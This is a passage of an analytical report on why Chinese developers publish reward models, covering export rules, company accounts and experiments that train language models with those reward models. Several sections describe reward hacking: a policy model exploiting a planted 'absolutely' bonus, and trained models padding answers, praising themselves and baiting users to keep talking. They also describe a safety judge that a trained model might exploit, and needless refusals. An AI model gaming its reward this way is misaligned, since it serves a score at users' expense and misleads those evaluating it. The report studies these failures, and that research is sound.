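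On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list, as CSET explains. The official notice, 商务部's *就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), also introduced a rule, effective immediately, that anyone who transfers one of the listed technologies abroad, or licenses it for use there, must register first.

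The ministries made generous exceptions for open source. 商务部 (2026) told journalists that new open-source releases would get automatic licences and that technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. Within a week, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had used the registration system and then released models openly.

Even so, the draft restricts open models slightly more than closed ones. A Chinese company could let foreign customers use a restricted model over the internet without an export licence, but it would need a licence, although an automatic one, to publish the weights. A government pushing companies to publish weights would more likely have done the opposite. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece by Catherine Thorbecke, reasonably concludes that Beijing was still allowing open releases while making clear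 that it could stop them.

The exception for public technology should cover the reward models that the three organisations have already published. New ones are less certain to be exempt. The 23 technologies concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. If the ministries count reward models as large models, the makers may have to register before they upload a new one. Registration is only paperwork, but it could discourage a team that was releasing a by-product because doing so took almost no effort.

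玉渊谭天 also defends openness as safer. It argues that American policy assumes AI is safe only if a few organisations hold the most advanced technology. Training a leading model takes enormous resources, but testing one for dangers takes far less, so open models let many more people check for risks. The same argument would apply to reward models, but it appeared two years after the first of them and is about language models.

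### Did the companies or the state come first?

A competing explanation is that Chinese companies chose openness for business reasons and the government endorsed it after it had worked. The order of events supports this. DeepSeek surprised the world with an open reasoning model in January 2025, the AI Plus opinions followed in August, and Xi's appeal came a year after that. Webster notes that for much of this period, observers expected the government to force companies to close their models. They would have had little reason to expect this if the government had been making companies open them.

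The weights of ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B, two reward models from outside China, were public before any of the three Chinese organisations published theirs, and Chinese industrial policy had nothing to do with their release. Researchers evidently have their own reasons to share reward models, and Kunlun's team was joining an existing practice.

State policy could still influence these releases without an explicit order. Chinese companies can tell what officials like, and a company that acts on such a guess leaves no document behind. Official praise may also sustain a practice it didn't start. Now that Xi has publicly called for open source, Alibaba would find it awkward to close all its Qwen language models. But that pressure applies to models that officials have heard of, and probably nobody in the government would notice if Alibaba or Kunlun stopped publishing reward models.

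## Company accounts and comparison with other developers

Customers could notice reward models even if officials may hardly do so. A company that earns money from something people need to train language models can give away a reward model and recover the cost from that business. Alibaba and Kunlun are listed and must publish accounts, so outsiders can check whether each has such a business.

### How a free reward model could raise sales

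Economists call two products complements when people buy more of one as the other gets cheaper. A reward model is a complement to rented computers, because anyone who trains a language model with it needs machines. It can also work as an advertisement, since someone who downloads a free model learns its maker's name and may later buy something unrelated. Almost any company can hope for such publicity, but the complement argument applies only to companies that sell something useful to people who train models.

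The following example uses invented numbers. A cloud company has 1,000 customers who fine-tune open language models on its machines. It publishes a reward model, and 100 of these customers use it to start RLHF, which takes more computing power than their old method. Each of the 100 spends an extra $15,000 a year on the company's machines, and the company keeps 30 per cent of that, or $4,500, as profit. Its extra profit is $450,000 a year. If the reward model cost $300,000 to make, the company is $150,000 ahead after a year.

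But customers can use the same file on a cheaper cloud. If half of them do their extra training elsewhere, the company earns only $225,000, which is $75,000 short of covering its costs. If it had already built the reward model for its own use and spent only $20,000 preparing it for release, it would still make a $205,000 profit, and five customers would be enough to cover the cost. The complement argument is therefore much stronger when the reward model is also a by-product.

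The example overstates the benefit to the company. It assumes that all 100 customers took up RLHF because of this reward model, but some would have done so anyway, since ArmoRM and others were already free. It also ignores what competitors gain. A company that sells access to its own chatbot might lose far more than $205,000 if a rival used the reward model to improve a competing chatbot.

### Alibaba's cloud business

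Alibaba has a business that could benefit from open releases. Its cloud segment, which now includes its chip designer T-Head, had revenue of 60.973 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). AI-related products brought in 17.918 billion yuan, and their revenue more than doubled from a year earlier for the thirteenth quarter in a row, according to 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026).

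AI-related products therefore made up 29 per cent of cloud revenue. A quarter earlier the share was 26 per cent, or 12.376 billion yuan out of 48.437 billion, by the figures in Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). These products accounted for about 44 per cent of the growth in cloud revenue between the two quarters. Alibaba Cloud quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as saying after the March quarter that AI-related products made up 30 per cent of the cloud unit's revenue from outside customers and would pass 50 per cent in about a year.

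Some of these customers train models. Alibaba counts more than 650 outside customers for T-Head's AI chips, in industries such as autonomous driving and finance, and says the chips can handle training, fine-tuning and running finished models. But the AI-related category is broad, and Alibaba describes the business as moving towards models, AI computing and agents. A bank that pays to use a closed Qwen model and a start-up that rents chips to fine-tune an open one could both count towards the total. The figures don't show how much revenue depends on open weights, let alone on reward models.

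According to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*, Wu said that the stronger the models Alibaba offers as a paid online service, the more attractive its other products become. This is a reason to have good models, but it would apply equally if Alibaba published none of them.

Alibaba's profits and losses fit the argument better. In the June quarter, its cloud segment had an adjusted operating profit of 5.628 billion yuan. A separate segment that includes the model laboratories, the Qwen consumer app and an office agent called QwenWork had revenue of 3.338 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 13.861 billion, more than four times its loss a year earlier. Securities Times (2026) reports in *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* that this segment's revenue rose to 4.44 billion yuan in the September quarter. Losing heavily on models while profiting from renting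 out computers is consistent with treating models as a complement to the cloud business, but also with investing in a new product that Alibaba hopes to charge for later.

A reward model is also too small to affect figures of this size. Alibaba's capital spending in the June quarter was 67.678 billion yuan. If a reward model cost 10 million yuan to make (another invented figure), that would be about 0.015 per cent of the quarter's capital spending. Managers could have approved it without a sales forecast.

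WorldPM-72B could bring a cloud company business, since most people who want to use such a large model will have to rent machines. But it had 18 downloads in a month, so it can't have brought in much rental income unless one or two users rented a lot of computing.

### Where Kunlun earns its money

Kunlun released its general reward models while it was losing money. It lost about 1.6 billion yuan in 2024, according to its annual report. *昆仑万维(300418)：26Q3收入维持高速增长*, a note by 陈, 陈 and 赵 (2026) for the brokerage Guotai Haitong, reports that the company lost another 665 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025 and made a profit of about 3 million yuan on revenue of 8.937 billion yuan in the same months of 2026.

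That profit is fragile. The financial news site 中财网 reports a loss of 1.088 billion yuan excluding one-off items in *昆仑万维AI短剧放量驱动收入高增* (2026), though it's unclear whether this covers the third quarter or all nine months. It also puts selling costs at 69.3 per cent of revenue. Kunlun evidently spends heavily on finding customers, so it would have good reason to want cheaper publicity.

Kunlun's AI revenue was 4.321 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 168 per cent and nearly half of the company's total. In July it had announced annualised AI revenue of more than $800 million, according to ITBear's *昆仑万维披露天工AI业务ARR突破8亿美元*. An annualised figure projects recent recurring revenue over a full year, so one good month can inflate it. Kunlun's figure is consistent with the later results, since 4.321 billion yuan in nine months is equivalent to about $850 million a year.

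Short dramas, which people watch on their phones in brief episodes, accounted for more than $700 million of the annualised figure. Kunlun's DramaWave app charges viewers, mainly in wealthier markets such as Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea, while its FreeReels app is free and carries advertising. By September 2026, according to 陈 and colleagues, AI generated more than 95 per cent of new episodes on DramaWave. Viewers have no use for a reward model. Kunlun might use one to improve the dramas, but Skywork-Reward scores text, and the company would not need to publish a model to use it this way.

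AI tools brought in the remaining $100 million or so a year. Kunlun's main AI tool is Skywork, an office agent that shares its name with the reward models and that the company advertised at the end of its 2025 announcement. A developer who knew the Skywork name from Hugging Face might be more willing to try the agent. This is an advertising effect, since people can use either product without the other.

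The accounts can't rule out such an effect, because even a very small one could pay off. Even by the highest estimate, human labels for the second generation cost Kunlun about $350,000, or 0.35 per cent of a year's revenue from AI tools at the 2026 rate. A rise of that size would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales. This comparison still favours the sales explanation too much, because it understates the rise Kunlun would have needed to recover the cost. The company keeps only part of its revenue as profit and probably sold fewer tools when it released the models in 2025.

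Investors are a more plausible audience than customers. In 2024 and 2025 Kunlun was spending heavily on AI without making a profit, and it had to persuade shareholders that the money was well spent. Kunlun reported its RewardBench results to them. Few shareholders can judge a language model, but first place in a ranking is easy to understand. A good reputation could help a company raise money even if it sold no subscriptions. However, no public evidence links the reward models to a change in Kunlun's share price.

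### Testing the sales motive at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Lab has no shareholders and publishes no comparable accounts, so the comparison has to rest on its releases. If companies release reward models mainly to raise sales, an institute with little to sell should release far fewer. But the lab accounts for four of the twelve main releases or groups of releases, the same number as Kunlun if the shared entry on process reward models counts for each company.

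Researchers from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that sells its own language models, co-wrote the InternLM2 technical report, so SenseTime could profit from the project even if Shanghai AI Lab does not. But SenseTime would have had little reason to want the reward models published, since as a partner it could presumably have used them privately and kept them from its competitors.

The laboratory may also want to show its funders that companies use its work, but that motive is closer to reputation or state policy than to sales. Sales therefore don't explain the laboratory's releases. This slightly weakens the sales explanation for the two companies too, because researchers in similar circumstances release reward models without that motive.

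### Alibaba's changing policy on its best models

Alibaba's motives became easier to see when its incentives changed. As AI revenue grew in 2025 and 2026, the company kept most of its best language models closed but continued to publish smaller ones.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Open |
| First half of 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
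| First half of 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
| About May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

*Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that Alibaba kept the largest Qwen3 language model closed but openly released a model for text and images. The following year, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* treated closed flagships as a trend and noted that Alibaba had also begun charging for access to Qwen Code, its programming tool.

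Alibaba then reversed course. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked third in overall intelligence on tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported two days later that Alibaba had shown a preview of Qwen3.8 and promised to open it too. Quartz (2026) described Qwen3.8 as a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, the first of this scale that Alibaba had opened.

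Competition is a good explanation for the change. Once developers could download a rival model of similar quality, Alibaba could charge less for a closed model and risked losing developers to Moonshot. Politics may also have contributed, since Xi Jinping had publicly called for open source less than two weeks before Xinhua's report. The timing is consistent with either explanation, or both.

On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed. It costs $1.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Stan contrasts the decision with earlier Qwen flagships, although Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max closed. Xi's appeal was only four months old at the time, so if it had been the main reason for opening Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba would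 have had almost as much reason to open Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba seems to open a model when it expects to gain more from wide use than from charging for access, and for its best models that expectation can change within three months. The export rules proposed in October, which are slightly stricter for open weights than for paid access, might have encouraged it to keep Qwen4-Max closed. But paperwork was evidently not a serious obstacle, since Alibaba planned to publish small and medium-sized Qwen4 models later, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

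The same reasoning fits Alibaba's decision to keep the general reward model behind Qwen2.5 private. Alibaba reversed its decision to keep Qwen3.8-Max private, but it never did so for the reward model. No competitor had released the reward model behind a leading chatbot, so Alibaba was under no pressure to match such a release.

### Reward models after verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards became much more popular after January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained largely with fixed checks on mathematics and code. Laboratories that could train this way had less need for learned reward models in those subjects. If reward-model releases depended on that need, they should have declined.

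The releases continued after R1, but their subjects changed. Five of the twelve main releases came between May and the autumn of 2025, and another two in 2026. These seven covered general preferences, images, safety and written critiques, where an answer key is often impossible, and none was mainly a mathematics model. Alibaba's last mathematics reward models, which scored individual steps of a solution, appeared in the same month as R1.

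This supports the by-product explanation for Alibaba. Its researchers seem to have published reward models for the problems they were working on, and to have stopped publishing them for mathematics when fixed checks replaced them for much of that work. A company that wanted only publicity could have kept entering mathematics models in rankings, though it might have judged that nobody cared about them any more.

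The teams releasing Alibaba's reward models also changed. The Qwen team's last main reward model release was WorldPM-72B in May 2025, and the two in 2026 came from groups working on characters and images. Application teams like these may publish a model to accompany a paper without any company-wide plan to release reward models, so Alibaba's decision to stop openly releasing its flagship models may not have affected them.

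Kunlun's change was sharper. It has had no main reward-model release since July 2025, while its AI revenue has grown rapidly. When it announced the $800 million figure, it boasted of rankings won by its video, music and game models. National Business Daily (2026) reports in *昆仑万维三季报出炉* that Kunlun's strategy rests on four kinds of model: video, music, games, and general text and images. These are meant to support its dramas, music and games. Kunlun's publicity in summer 2025 was about reward models, but its equivalent press release in August 2026 was titled *The First Year of World Models* (2026). World models simulate an environment, such as the inside of a game.

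Kunlun still releases other models openly. 中财网 reports that it published Matrix-Game 4.0, a game model that could bring developers to a business Kunlun wants to build. That makes it a much better complement to Kunlun's business than Skywork-Reward was. If the reward models had been raising sales of its AI tools, Kunlun would have had more reason to keep releasing them as those sales grew. The lack of new reward models since 2025 fits better with reputation as the motive, because a company with a fast-growing business and well-ranked models in other fields no longer needs a reward model to get noticed.

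The by-product explanation could also account for the silence, since Kunlun may have trained fewer general language models and therefore built fewer reward models. But Kunlun put work into the first two generations of reward models for public use, which counts against that explanation for those releases.

### Developers outside the three

Nvidia is the best example of the complement argument. In June 2024, a month before InternLM's first release, it published Nemotron-4-340B-Reward along with a language model of the same size. Nvidia designed each model in the family to fit on one of its own servers with eight H100 chips. Anyone who trains a model with Nvidia's reward models will probably do it on Nvidia's hardware, whichever cloud they rent it from. So Nvidia, unlike the cloud company in the invented example, loses little when users run its free models on another company's cloud.

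Nvidia can also afford to give away human preference data, which is expensive to collect. Its HelpSteer3 dataset, published in 2025, includes more than 40,000 preference comparisons by human annotators, and anyone may use them commercially. Kunlun withheld labels of this kind. Nvidia also released the reward model it used to train its chat model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, while Alibaba kept the general reward model behind Qwen2.5 private. A company with a strong complementary product seems more willing to release what its rivals keep private.

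Kunlun and Qwen both used HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset released by Nvidia. Nvidia in turn built its AceMath models, including two reward models for mathematics, on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhilin Wang, who questioned Kunlun's later scores, works at Nvidia and leads the HelpSteer project. He therefore has a stake in his complaint that leaderboards put developers who share data at a disadvantage, though the complaint may still be right.

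A developer can have reason to release a reward model without having a complementary product to sell. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) sells no chips or cloud services, and it published a reward model with Tülu 3, its 2024 set of language models, together with the training data and code. That release was more complete than any from the three Chinese organisations, except perhaps the first Skywork release. Ai2 exists to do open research, so publishing is close to its whole purpose. Shanghai AI Laboratory is more like Ai2 than like Alibaba, although it has been less willing than Ai2 to share its preference pairs.

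DeepSeek's reasons for publishing generative reward models in 2025 are harder to identify. It sells access to its language models at low prices, and it hardly needed more attention because R1 had already made it famous. It also built the main reward model on Google's Gemma, so the release looks like the product of a research paper. Like Alibaba, DeepSeek has shared research on reward models but kept private the ones closest to its product. It has not published the reward models that it used to make R1 helpful and harmless.

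OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their main reward models private. But Anthropic published about 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers in 2022, and OpenAI published 800,000 labels on individual steps in mathematics solutions in 2023. The companies were most open about this kind of data before chatbots became a large business. OpenAI and Google have since released open-weight language models, gpt-oss and Gemma, without the reward models used to train them.

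The complement argument does not fit Google well. Like Alibaba, Google rents out computers, designs its own AI chips, publishes smaller language models and keeps its best ones closed. If a cloud business were enough to make a company release reward models, Google should have released them too. It may value its reward models more than Alibaba does, or it may have fewer researchers who want to publish them. Alibaba's cloud business makes a release easier to justify, but something else must explain why the two companies differ.

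All the developers compared here that publish reward models can gain recognition from other researchers, and many had already built the models for their own work. These two motives fit these developers best. State policy doesn't explain why Nvidia and Ai2 publish reward models, and a sales motive doesn't explain why Ai2 and Shanghai AI Laboratory do. Recruitment might also matter to all of them, but it can't be decisive, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete hard for staff without publishing their reward models.

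American companies, universities and non-profits also release reward models openly, and not all Chinese developers that favour open weights do so. Xinhua's list of what Moonshot published with Kimi K3 included the weights, a technical report and the main infrastructure used for training, but no reward model. Most of the laboratories that keep their reward models private have a leading chatbot whose behaviour they want to protect. Kunlun had no such product. Alibaba did, and it kept that chatbot's reward model private.

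## What training with these reward models improves

The most direct way to find out what a reward model is good for is to train a language model with it and measure what changes. In the main experiments of this kind, the language models became much more capable at chat and somewhat more capable at other tasks. Only Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork project reported large safety gains, and its developers ran the tests themselves.

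### Kunlun's training test

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with four Skywork reward models. They started with the base versions, which had not been trained as assistants, and fine-tuned them on example answers before using reinforcement learning on difficult prompts from their own pool of preference data. The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard).

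| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 29.1 | 34.3 |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Then trained with Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Then trained with Skywork-Reward 27B (2024) | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Then trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Then trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official chat version, for comparison | 40.2 | 51.2 |

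With the best reward model, Llama gained 7.7 points over fine-tuning alone and Qwen gained 12.3. Both ended slightly ahead of the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba released. These are capability gains, because the benchmarks measure how well a model answers ordinary requests and do not measure safety.

Training with the 2024 model, which has 8 billion parameters, made Llama worse, although that model scored 93.1 on RewardBench. The new 4-billion-parameter model scored almost the same, 93.4, but Llama ended up 6.6 points higher with it. The average over Kunlun's seven reward-model benchmarks was a better guide, ranking the four reward models in the same order as the training results for both language models. Four models are a small sample, but this supports Kunlun's decision to stop relying on RewardBench alone.

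Kunlun ran this test itself, and the design may have favoured the second-generation models. The prompts came from the company's preference data, so these models had probably been trained on many of them.

### Why a scoring test is not enough

Liu and colleagues measured how well their reward models judge safety. In the harmlessness section of the RMB benchmark, a reward model must pick the best of several answers. Their main second-generation model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.8 there, compared with 68.2 for GPT-4o and 59.9 for Kunlun's 27-billion-parameter model of 2024. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, however, the new model did no better than the 2024 model (96.7 compared with 96.9), perhaps because that test leaves so little room for improvement.

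Kunlun also compared its reward models with human judgement, because AI systems or automatic methods produce the labels in most reward-model benchmarks. The same 8-billion-parameter model matched human judgement on 81.2 per cent of pairs, while GPT-4o matched it on 74.3 per cent. The test covered general preferences, not safety specifically, and the pairs are private. If Kunlun labelled them by the same rules as its training data, its model had an advantage over GPT-4o.

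A reward model can do well on tests like these and still train a language model badly. The tests use a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy model keeps producing new ones, which makes reward hacking possible.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) showed how quickly this can happen by deliberately adding a flaw to a Skywork reward model, a bonus for any answer containing the word "absolutely". The share of the policy model's answers containing the word rose from 3 per cent to 95 per cent in 100 training steps. For a second policy model, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, the share rose from 1 per cent to 96 per cent in 70 steps. A scoring test would probably have missed the flaw, because few ordinary answers contain the word.

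The training prompts matter too. Even a reward model that reliably scores a refusal above bomb-making instructions can't teach a language model to refuse unless those prompts include dangerous requests. Kunlun's model has a harmlessness score of 82.8, which is good evidence that it could be useful for safety training, but not that any language model became safer.

### POLAR and its competitors

Dou and colleagues compared reward models from all three organisations in the same training setup. They trained four existing chat models on about 1.25 million prompts using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then tested them on 20 benchmarks covering chat, instruction following, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The table gives the average score for the largest reward model of each type.

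| Language model | Before training | InternLM2-Reward 20B | Skywork-Reward 27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 47.7 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

Training with POLAR gave the best results for all four language models. WorldPM-72B, in a version that Qwen had fine-tuned on a public preference dataset, gave the second-best results, ahead of Kunlun's far more popular 2024 models. Qwen had already reported gains from using WorldPM in its own RLHF, and this experiment suggests that the model also works outside Alibaba. The second Skywork generation came out too late to be included.

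The researchers were testing their own model against others, so the size of POLAR's lead should be treated with some caution. They had less reason to favour Alibaba over Kunlun, although three of them had also worked on WorldPM.

POLAR also had help that the others did not, since its reference answers came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Dou and colleagues tried giving the other reward models the references as well, but those models worked better without them. To find out what each part of the method contributed, the team built two simpler reward models and used them to train InternLM3-8B:

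- A conventional reward model, trained on the same human rankings as POLAR, raised the average from 56.5 to 59.7.
- A reward model that also used reference answers raised it to 60.8.
- The full POLAR model, with its first phase of training on unlabelled answers, raised it to 63.2.

About half the gain therefore came from ordinary preference training, and more than a third from POLAR's new first phase. Fine-tuning InternLM3-8B directly on the reference answers left its average at 56.4, so copying them would not have been enough.

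This comparison is also good evidence that reward models' test scores can be misleading. The second and third reward models predicted human preferences with 76.5 and 76.3 per cent accuracy (78.4 and 77.7 on harmlessness alone), but training with the third produced the better language model.

Most of the improvement was in chat. Training with POLAR-7B raised Llama's average on the chat benchmarks from 15.6 to 37.0, but its coding average only from 70.7 to 72.1. Some of the other reward models improved chat but lowered scores in other skills. The larger InternLM2 model raised Llama's chat average to 26.5 but cut its coding average to 58.6.

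None of the 20 benchmarks tests safety, including AlignBench, which the researchers group with the general chat benchmarks. Leaving out safety tests was a missed opportunity, because some of their prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset built to make assistants both helpful and harmless. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether the training made the language models safer or less safe.

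### Mathematics

Training with Qwen's mathematics reward models improves capability almost by definition, since they reward better solutions to mathematics problems. The clearest result is still Qwen's best-of-eight test, in which a small language model outperformed one more than four times its size when a reward model picked the best of its eight answers. But the smaller model itself had not improved, and it would lose this advantage without the reward model.

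Qwen trained Qwen2-Math with the same reward model, but Qwen2-Math's scores also reflect the rest of its training. Measuring the reward model's contribution would require a second training run without it. Kunlun's comparison gives the selection results some outside support, since the successor model did better than Kunlun's own process reward models.

Training with general reward models improves mathematics less reliably. About half of the pairs that Kunlun selected from the Magpie datasets for its first reward models were mathematics problems. Even so, in Dou and colleagues' experiment, training with either of the 2024 Skywork models lowered Llama's mathematics average from 67.6 to about 66.2. POLAR-7B raised it to 72.2, but it could compare each answer with a reference solution. Verifiable rewards avoid the problem for questions with a known answer.

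### An independent test at Princeton

Bhaskar and colleagues, who work mainly at Princeton University and had no stake in Kunlun's success, tested whether language models chat better if they reason at length before answering. In most experiments, they used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the smaller of Kunlun's retrained 2024 reward models. They trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,500 real user requests.

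After fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning with the reward model raised the average on three chat benchmarks by 15 to 25 points in all eight main comparisons. The official chat version of Llama-3.1-8B had the best result, rising from 19.4 to 44.0 with reasoning. It also beat GPT-4o on WildBench, 50.4 to 46.2.

This is hard to reconcile with Kunlun's finding that the same reward model made Llama worse. On the second version of Arena-Hard, Llama without reasoning fell from 3.1 to 1.6 in Kunlun's test but rose from 5.1 to 16.3 in Princeton's. The two groups used different prompts, example answers and training settings, any of which could explain the difference. Kunlun may have found settings that suited its new models better than its old one.

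Bhaskar and colleagues also trained Llama with a second-generation Skywork model. Its chat average was 1.0 point higher than with the older model without reasoning, and 3.6 points higher with reasoning. In Kunlun's own test on Llama, the newer 8-billion-parameter model led the older one by 9.3 points. The averages cover different benchmarks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the newer generation's advantage seems smaller in the independent test. Both generations did far better than ArmoRM. With reasoning, Llama's chat average was 14.8 after training with ArmoRM and 35.4 with the older Skywork model.

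Training also weakened some abilities. With the second-generation reward model and reasoning, Llama's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 to 47.7. The older reward model caused no such loss, but training with it damaged the ability to follow precise instructions, such as a request to avoid commas. On IFEval, which tests this ability, the official chat version of Llama fell from 75.6 to 57.1 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with reasoning. Most of the drop came during reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether an answer has obeyed such an instruction.

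They also found signs of ordinary reward hacking when no flaw had been planted. After reinforcement learning, Llama's answers were about 170 words longer. The share containing self-praise, such as "comprehensive", rose by 11 percentage points without reasoning and 22 with it. The share ending with an attempt to keep the user talking rose by 18 and 23 points, respectively. These habits are minor compared with helping someone build a weapon, but they are small failures of alignment because the model is optimizing for a high score at the user's expense.

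AI judges may have the same bias towards long, confident answers as a reward model, so human evaluation was a useful check. In a blind comparison on 50 requests, human evaluators preferred the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Meta's official 70-billion-parameter version 60 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but with so few requests it could be due to chance.

None of the Princeton group's 11 benchmarks tests safety, and the group's choice of prompts shows why developers might neglect it. The group rejected a broader public collection partly because it contains many jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. When the group trained Llama on a random sample of that collection, its chat average was 25.5, about 10 points lower than with ordinary user requests. The sample also contained a lot of mathematics, so the jailbreak prompts may not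 be the main cause, but a team that wants the best chat score has a reason to leave both out.

### Safety as a cost in Kunlun's data

For Kunlun's first reward models, Liu and colleagues took their safety data from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of harmful and harmless prompts with both refusals and helpful answers. They marked the refusal as better when the prompt was harmful and the helpful answer as better when it was harmless. A reward model trained on these pairs should learn to discourage both dangerous answers and needless refusals.

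An early version of the reward model, trained on the other datasets, already handled the straightforward pairs well, so the team dropped them. That left the adversarial pairs, in which the prompt disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious. Because the full set hurt general judgement more than it helped safety, the team kept only the pairs that the early version ranked correctly. Safety scores still improved, and general performance hardly changed.

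The compromise makes sense for a general-purpose reward model, but it removed the pairs most likely to teach the model something new about safety. Some of those pairs may have had wrong or debatable labels, in which case dropping them was right. Liu and colleagues don't report how many were mislabelled and how many were just difficult. Safety pairs made up about 8 per cent of the final training data.

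Kunlun's team faced the same trade-off when it chose a loss function for the larger model. Cross-entropy produced the highest safety score on RewardBench, 94.0, compared with 92.0 for the usual Bradley-Terry loss. But it lowered the chat score from 95.8 to 74.9, so the team chose Bradley-Terry, which had the best average. Safety was one of several goals for Kunlun, and the company gave up some of it when the gain would have hurt other scores too much.

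### Safety as a goal at Shanghai AI Laboratory

An ordinary reward model combines all preferences into one score, so its developers must balance safety against other goals within that model. *SafeWork-R1* instead introduces separate reward models for safety, values and knowledge, and AI45Research later published all three. Developers can then balance these goals while training the language model, by adjusting the weight and timing of each reward.

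The researchers noticed that language models tend to forget safety training if they later learn harder tasks. They therefore trained general ability first, then safety, values and general ability together. In a later stage, fixed checks scored answers to general questions, while the learned reward models scored answers about safety and values.

Shanghai AI Lab built the safety reward model from about 45,000 examples that combined text and images, with human-labelled answers. It added 20,000 harmless requests to discourage needless refusals, along with some public safety data. On the lab's own test set, the model was right 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. On SIUO, a public benchmark, it scored 88.6 per cent, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the much larger model it was meant to help improve, scored 98.2 per cent.

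The next table compares Qwen2.5-VL-72B with SafeWork-R1, the model that the laboratory made from it. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests with images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Requests that an image can make dangerous | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | Text and images that are harmless alone but risky together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
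| XSTest-Safe | Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES | Values under adversarial Chinese prompts | 39.1 | 65.3 |
| M³oralBench (response) | Moral responses to text and images | 75.7 | 70.9 |

The average of the first four rose from 63.4 to 89.2, and SIUO contributed about half of the gain. On XSTest, SafeWork-R1 refused fewer harmless requests than before, so needless refusals don't explain the gains. Its average on general benchmarks also rose, so the safety gains didn't come with a broad loss of capability. The decline in moral responses is the main exception to these otherwise strong results.

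The laboratory's jailbreak tests are less convincing because the judge was the same safety reward model that had supplied rewards during training. If SafeWork-R1 had learned to exploit a blind spot in that model, the tests would not detect it. In conversations of several turns, the share of harmless responses rose from 60.6 to 90.2 per cent, well above the 81.0 per cent of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the researchers read some of the conversations and found harmful answers that the reward model had not scored as very harmful. They used other judges for XSTest and FLAMES, so those results are more trustworthy.

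It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the published reward models. SafeWork-R1 went through supervised training on worked reasoning, several kinds of reinforcement learning and practice on rewritten jailbreak prompts, so comparing the finished model with its starting point measures their combined effect. Confidently wrong answers also fell from 43 to 8 per cent on four search tests, but the three reward models probably contributed little to this, because a separate training stage directly rewarded well-judged confidence.

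A more informative experiment would train one language model on the same prompts, some of them dangerous, with and without the safety reward model. A judge not involved in the training would then count harmful answers and needless refusals. Outsiders could include Skywork-Reward-V2 and POLAR in the same comparison, since all the weights are public. The safety reward model has only 7 billion parameters, and the Princeton runs used about 7,500 prompts, so a well-equipped university group could probably run an experiment of that size.

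## What safety researchers have learned from the released models

Outside researchers can also examine a reward model without training a language model with it. Since 2025, several groups have done this with Kunlun's and Shanghai AI Laboratory's models and found faults that a RewardBench score does not reveal. Some of their methods need only the scores the model outputs, which a company could sell through an online service. Others read or alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, so they require the weights.

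### Scoring every one-word answer

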